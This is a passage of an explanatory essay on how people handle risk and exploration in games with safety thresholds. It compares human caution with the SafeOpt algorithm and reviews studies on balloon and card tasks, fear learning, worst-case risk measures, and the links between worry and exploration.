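With a threshold, the number of trials left doesn't affect whether a risk is worth taking, because the possible gain and the possible loss both grow with it. Without a threshold, an early success adds points on many trials, while a failure loses points on only one. A player who wants the most points should therefore be far more cautious with a threshold than without one at the start of a round, but only slightly more cautious on the last trial. Comparing people's choices trial by trial would show whether they follow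 this pattern.

In a threshold round, a new input is worth trying if its chance of being safe is at least the known payoff divided by the new one. The tile open at the start of a grid round was worth about 75 on average, so a new tile expected to pay 90 would need an 83 per cent chance of being safe. This is close to the 80 per cent cut-off in the decision tree that Schulz and colleagues fitted to the grid choices, so players' caution on the grid may have been about right. Their 99 per cent cut-off for the line would make sense only if a player expected the new input to pay about 1 per cent more than the known one.

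These comparisons are rough because the cut-offs use a model's probabilities rather than the participants' own beliefs. They also assume that losing a trial means losing its full value. If the average used for the bonus excluded lost trials, even the 80 per cent cut-off was too strict for someone who cared only about money.

### Whether SafeOpt is the right standard

With β = 3, SafeOpt requires each input to have about a 99.9 per cent chance of being safe, however many points it might earn. Suppose the untried input in the example has a 95 per cent chance of being safe. Trying it earns 855 points on average, compared with 600 for staying put. SafeOpt would not try it, even if it could earn 9,000 points per trial. That is appropriate when a failure injures a patient, but a player who wants the most points should try it.

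SafeOpt is therefore the wrong standard for judging people's earnings in these games. Someone who takes more risks than SafeOpt may be playing well, because matching its level of risk may mean giving up points.

Trying expanders, by contrast, can benefit even a player who cares only about points. Suppose a safe expander yields 55 points instead of 60, and a good result would make it safe to try an input that yields 90. With ten trials left, trying the expander loses 5 points but can gain 30 on each of the other nine trials, or 270 in all, so it is worthwhile if the chance of success is above 2 per cent. If the better input is three such steps away, the required chance is still only 7 per cent. Schulz and colleagues suggested that participants may have felt ten trials were too few for this, but in this example ten are enough.

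A player who maximised points would weigh the chance of failure against the payoff and what they might learn from each result. None of the four choice rules in the experiments did this. A simple rule that comes closer multiplies an input's probability of safety by the output it would give if safe. In the earlier comparison of the four rules, the product is 6 × 1.00 = 6.0 for input A and 9 × 0.98 = 8.8 for input B, so this rule picks B, whereas the probability-of-safety rule picks A. Testing both rules on the same choices would show whether people ignored payoffs or considered them.

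### Balloons and cards

Psychologists also study caution with two simpler games in which one bad outcome ends the trial. In the Balloon Analogue Risk Task, each pump of a virtual balloon adds money to a temporary account, and the player loses that money if the balloon bursts before they collect it. In the version of the Columbia Card Task that gives immediate feedback, the player turns over cards one at a time. Each good card adds points, while a loss card subtracts many points and ends the round.

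If a balloon is equally likely to burst at any of 128 pumps, a player who plans to stop after k pumps collects on average

$$k\left(1-\frac{k}{128}\right)$$

pumps' worth of money. This is highest at 64 pumps, but people typically stop well before that. Stopping at 50 loses only 5 per cent of the best average, while stopping at 30 loses 28 per cent. A little too much caution is therefore cheap, which may be one reason why it persists.

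The card game has a similar best stopping point. It has 32 cards, including one loss card. Each good card earns 30 points, and the loss card carries a penalty of 250. With n cards left, turning over another is worthwhile while 30(n − 1) is greater than 250, so the player should stop when nine remain.

A burst balloon wipes out past winnings, so a player has more to lose with every pump and may stop early to protect what they have. That motive doesn't apply in a threshold round, where past winnings are safe and a failure takes away only future trials. The balloon and card games also leave out similarity between inputs, so they can show how people feel about a loss that ends the game but not how people judge an input they haven't tried.

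### Protecting a reserve

People may bring habits to these games from situations in which running out of something is fatal. In *Maintaining Homeostasis by Decision-Making* (2015), Korn and Bach tested this idea with a virtual foraging game. Players lost energy over time and starved if it reached zero. They repeatedly chose between two environments, which differed in the probability of gaining energy. Their choices depended on both the probability of starving and how much energy they could expect to have at the end. The same was true when Korn and Bach presented equivalent gambles as a casino game, with no mention of food.

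Protecting a reserve sometimes requires taking a risk. An animal that has 2 units of energy and needs 5 to survive the night will die if it picks a patch that reliably gives 2. It should prefer a patch that gives 6 units one time in three and otherwise nothing. If it has 4 units in reserve, the reliable patch is the better choice.

Animals also weigh one bodily need against another. Mahajan and Seymour describe experiments in which hunger or thirst suppressed lasting pain from an injury. This frees an animal to look for food or water instead of tending the wound. They conclude that biological safety is a priority that shifts with an animal's needs rather than a fixed constraint.

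The threshold games had no reserve of this kind, because a player with 500 points was in as much danger as a player with 50. The explanation could still apply if people treated staying in the round as something to protect. An experiment could test this by letting players survive one bad output for every 200 points they had saved. People who protect a reserve should then take more risks as their savings grow.

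### Attention to the worst outcomes

Another possibility is that people judge an option by its worst outcomes instead of its average. The conditional value at risk (CVaR), a standard measure of this, averages only the worst fraction ζ of possible outcomes.

Suppose a gamble yields 90 with 80 per cent probability and 20 otherwise. Its average is 76, more than a certain 60. The worst 40 per cent of outcomes are half 20s and half 90s, so they average 55. Someone who considers only those outcomes will take the certain 60, while someone who considers the worst 50 per cent, which average 62, will take the gamble.

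*Individual differences in tail risk sensitive exploration using Bayes-adaptive Markov decision processes* (Shen and Dayan, 2025) uses this measure to explain how 26 mice explored an unfamiliar object in a familiar arena. All the mice first approached cautiously, with their noses towards the object and their tails behind. Twelve "brave" mice later switched to a confident approach, in which they exposed their tails, and spent a lot of time at the object before losing interest. Five "intermediate" mice also switched but did not lose interest in this way. Nine "timid" mice never switched.

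In the model, a mouse gains information by staying near the object but believes that the longer it stays, the more likely a predator is to detect it. A cautious approach yields less information than a confident one but gives the mouse a better chance of escape. After each visit without an attack, the mouse lowers its estimate of the danger. Mice can differ in how dangerous they expect the object to be, how readily they change their minds, and how much weight they give to the worst outcomes.

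Willingness to change a belief affects how much an animal explores. Suppose two mice both believe that staying for a second moment carries a 20 per cent risk of detection, but one holds this belief as loosely as if it came from a single earlier visit and the other as firmly as if it came from 100. After ten uneventful visits, the first mouse's estimate has dropped to about 2 per cent, while the second's is still 18 per cent. The second mouse therefore keeps its visits short, so it can't learn that longer ones are safe. Shen and Dayan describe timid mice as censoring their own experience in this way, and people who avoid expanders do something similar.

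The model reproduces how often and how long the mice visited, but it does not clearly separate their beliefs from their attitude to risk, because expecting a lot of danger and giving extra weight to bad outcomes can lead to the same behaviour. Similarly, in the gamble above, a person who believes the chance of winning 90 is 50 per cent instead of 80 expects an average of 55, and so turns it down even without giving extra weight to bad outcomes. Asking participants in the threshold games how likely each input was to be safe would help distinguish the two explanations.

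People can also attend to the worst outcomes in different ways when they make a series of choices. A balloon player might set a tolerance for risk once for the whole balloon, or apply the same tolerance anew at every pump. Mahajan and Seymour report early modelling results suggesting that setting it once leads to more caution within a single balloon. The order of choices may therefore matter as much as a person's general dislike of risk.

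### Fear that depends on uncertainty

People may also hold back because of an automatic fear response that competes with their pursuit of reward. *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making* (Mahajan, Tong and colleagues, 2025) models this with two learning systems. The instrumental system learns the value of each action, counting rewards and punishments together. The Pavlovian system learns only which situations bring punishment, and it pushes towards withdrawal. The Pavlovian system has weight ω, and the instrumental system has weight 1 − ω.

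Suppose the instrumental system favours approaching by 10 points and fear favours withdrawing by 15. The model approaches if 10(1 − ω) is greater than 15ω, so ω, the weight on fear, must be below 0.4. In the flexible version of the model, ω rises and falls with a running average of recent surprises, so fear has a strong influence when outcomes are unpredictable and a weaker one once they become familiar.

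The researchers first simulated learners that crossed a grid with painful squares to reach a goal. Among the fixed weights, 0.5 led to less pain than 0.1 but took more steps. A weight of 0.9 did badly on both measures because the learner was so fearful that it lost track of the goal. The flexible weight led to almost as little pain as 0.5 and took far fewer steps. In a second maze, a large reward lay behind painful squares and a small one was easy to reach. The learner without a fear system went to each reward about equally often, while learners with strong fear came to prefer the small one.

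They then tested 28 people in virtual reality. On each of 240 trials, a jellyfish appeared and the participant either touched it or pulled their hand back, trying to avoid a painful shock. In the first half of the trials, two of the four kinds of jellyfish delivered a shock 50 per cent of the time, whatever the participant did. In the second half, the right response to any jellyfish prevented the shock 80 per cent of the time. Participants received 89 shocks on average, compared with the 120 expected by chance.

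The model with a flexible fear weight predicted choices better than one with a fixed weight, and still did when the researchers added reaction times. But direct measures of choices and reaction times showed no significant effect, so the evidence depends on comparing the models. Uncertainty also only decreased during the task, so anything else that changes steadily over 240 trials, such as getting used to the shocks, could make a declining fear weight fit well. Mahajan and colleagues acknowledge that a stricter test would also make some outcomes less certain in the second half, and that a single system more sensitive to punishment might behave similarly.

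Fear can also outlast the danger. In *Costly avoidance of Pavlovian fear stimuli and the temporal dynamics* (2022), people gave up rewards to avoid a cue they had learned to fear. They avoided it less when the reward was high and less as the task went on, but still avoided it at the end of 324 trials in which the feared outcome never occurred. Information about fear influenced their decisions faster and more strongly than information about reward.

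If a flexible fear system also guides people in the threshold games, they should be most cautious early in a round, when the function is new and they are most uncertain about it, and become less cautious as they learn. But the worst result in those games was losing a round, and a system that evolved to prevent injury may respond less to lost points than to electric shocks.

People may also stay close to what they know because they don't trust their own future choices. Mahajan and Seymour describe a model by Zorowitz and colleagues in which a pessimistic learner values a situation partly by the worst thing it might do next. Suppose a step over a cliff costs 100 points, turning back costs nothing, and the learner gives equal weight to its best and worst options. Standing at the edge is then worth −50, one step back is worth −25, and two steps back is worth −12.5. A learner that trusted itself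 to turn back would value all three positions at 0. In the threshold games, such pessimism would make people avoid safe inputs next to possibly unsafe ones. Expanders are often at the edge of the certified set, so this could lead people to avoid them regardless of their own outputs.

### Worry can increase exploration

*Exploring the Unexplored*, a 2024 preprint by Witte, Wise, Huys and Schulz, reports two studies in which people who worried a lot explored more, although the accounts above might suggest they would explore less. Participants chose among options, with nearby options giving similar rewards, and the researchers added risks to mimic the downsides of exploring too much in real life. In the first study, they compared people's worrying with their choices. In the second, they used an exercise inspired by psychotherapy to reduce worry and tested whether exploration changed.

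People who worried more explored more. In the modelling, this was explained by a preference for new options, not by more random choices. The second study used an exercise to reduce worry, and the researchers conclude from it that worry may cause the extra exploration. An intervention is stronger evidence for this than a correlation, but the exercise may also have changed people's mood or how they approached the task.

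If worriers dislike not knowing what an option would bring, it would make sense for them to explore more, because trying the option tells them. With a danger threshold, their worry about the unknown conflicts with their worry about crossing the threshold, because trying an uncertain option might end the round.

A larger study, *Value-free random exploration is linked to impulsivity* (2022), found a similar but weak relationship. About 580 people answered questionnaires and chose among options that included new ones. Those with more symptoms of anxiety and depression had a slightly stronger preference for novelty in the fitted model (r = 0.14) and chose new options more often (r = 0.19). These correlations account for about 2 and 4 per cent of the differences between people.

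A wider review of 29 studies with 4,945 participants, *Reviewing explore/exploit decision-making as a transdiagnostic target for psychosis, depression, and anxiety* (Lloyd, Roiser and colleagues, 2024), found mixed results for anxiety. Lloyd and colleagues had predicted that anxious people would explore more, because sampling an uncertain option can reduce uncertainty. But they also note that unease can inhibit behaviour, so there is a plausible explanation for either more or less exploration.

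Some of the disagreement may come from treating sudden anxiety and everyday worry as the same state. In *Alterations in the amplitude and burst rate of beta oscillations* (2020), researchers made people anxious as they learned a pattern of key presses. Those made anxious during the first, exploratory phase varied their movements less and later scored lower than a control group. A group made anxious at a different stage did not score reliably lower than the controls. Each group had only 20 people. Sudden anxiety during exploration may therefore narrow behaviour even if everyday worry broadens it.

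Worry may also make it harder to stop avoiding something. *Humans perseverate on punishment avoidance goals in multigoal reinforcement learning* (2022) reports that worriers tended to keep avoiding punishment after their goal changed to seeking reward. In simulations, this habit prevented punishment as well as careful planning did but earned less reward. The link with worry was no longer significant under a stricter correction for multiple tests (p = 0.08), and the researchers call it tentative. If it is real, the same person could be both eager to try unfamiliar options and slow to return to options that once seemed dangerous.

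Other traits can also hide the effect of anxiety. Yan, Ebitz and colleagues (2025) found that anxiety and apathy are associated with opposite exploratory behaviours (*Distinct Computational Mechanisms of Uncertainty Processing Explain Opposing Exploratory Behaviors*). A study that measures only anxiety in people who are both anxious and apathetic could therefore find an effect in either direction or none.

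### How well the tasks measure a person

Correlations between anxiety and exploration also depend on whether people score similarly each time they do a task. In *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks but not linked to personality*, Witte, Thalmann and Schulz (2025) tested 175 people twice, six weeks apart, on three common bandit tasks with two to four options and no danger threshold.

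The reliability of the model's exploration measures ranged from 0.11 to 0.51, where 1 means that people kept exactly the same relative positions. A count of how often each person switched options was more reliable, at 0.56 to 0.69. Most of the questionnaires and memory tests scored above 0.75.

Low reliability weakens any correlation a study can observe. If the true correlation is r and the two measures have reliabilities a and b, the expected observed correlation is

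$$r\sqrt{ab}.$$

Suppose anxiety and exploration have a true correlation of 0.3, and the anxiety questionnaire has a reliability of 0.8. If the exploration measure has a reliability of 0.5, the observed correlation would be about 0.19, and a study would need about 215 people for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. If the measure's reliability is 0.105, the observed correlation would be about 0.09, and the study would need more than 1,000 people. Small studies can easily miss such an effect, and those that find a significant effect will tend to exaggerate its size.

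People's preferences for uncertain options were also only weakly correlated across tasks (0.12, 0.17 and 0.39). On average, people sought out uncertain options in one two-option task but avoided them in a four-option task whose rewards kept drifting, although neither task involved danger. A person's caution in a single game is therefore weak evidence that they are cautious in general.

Witte and colleagues improved the measurement of exploration by simplifying the models and combining measures across tasks. The combined measures did not correlate significantly with anxiety, depression or how much people said they explore, but they correlated strongly with working memory. Some apparent differences in exploration may therefore reflect how well people keep track of results.

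This doesn't directly contradict the worry studies, which measured worry rather than general anxiety, used a task with risks and similar neighbouring options, and tried to change worry in the second study. But the reliability results are a good reason to repeat them before drawing conclusions about individuals.

### Hard limits and prices

Most of the mechanisms above treat danger as a penalty that a large enough reward can outweigh, whereas SafeOpt's safety rule is a hard limit.

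| Mechanism | When a person refuses an input | Can a larger reward change this? | When does caution fade? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard limit | Its chance of failure is above a fixed level | No | Never, but new results can bring more inputs within the limit |
| Protecting a reserve | It makes running out too likely | Partly | When the reserve grows |
| Attention to the worst outcomes | Its worst outcomes are too bad on average | Only if failure is unlikely enough | When the person comes to expect less danger |
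| Fear that depends on uncertainty | Fear outweighs the expected reward | Usually | When outcomes become predictable |

A person who judges inputs only by their worst outcomes refuses some risks at any reward but accepts smaller ones if the reward is high enough. Suppose the person considers only the average of the worst 5 per cent of outcomes and can have 60 for certain. If an input has at least a 5 per cent chance of failing and yielding 20, the person refuses it whatever a success yields, because the worst 5 per cent of its outcomes are all failures. If the chance of failure is 3 per cent, the person refuses when a success yields 90, because the worst outcomes average 48, but accepts when it yields 150, because they average 72.

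Mahajan and Seymour describe the fear system as a soft constraint. It reduces harm but doesn't guarantee that harm stays below any limit. It needs little computation, and it keeps a memory of danger that later rewards can't erase. They also distinguish people who focus on the worst outcomes from people with an overactive fear response. The first group has a different goal from maximising the average, and may be pursuing it well. The second may have an ordinary goal but use a poor rule of thumb to reach it. For the second group, Mahajan and colleagues suggest that anxiety therapy might work better if it helped people tell controllable threats from uncontrollable ones than if it tried to reduce fear in general.

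Mahajan and Seymour say it is still unclear when people treat a harm as an absolute limit and when they weigh it against rewards. A threshold game could help to answer this by changing only the size of the reward. If the untried input in the ten-trial example gave 180 points instead of 90, a player who maximised points would need only a 33 per cent chance of success to try it, rather than 67 per cent. A player with a hard limit would require the same probability of safety as before.
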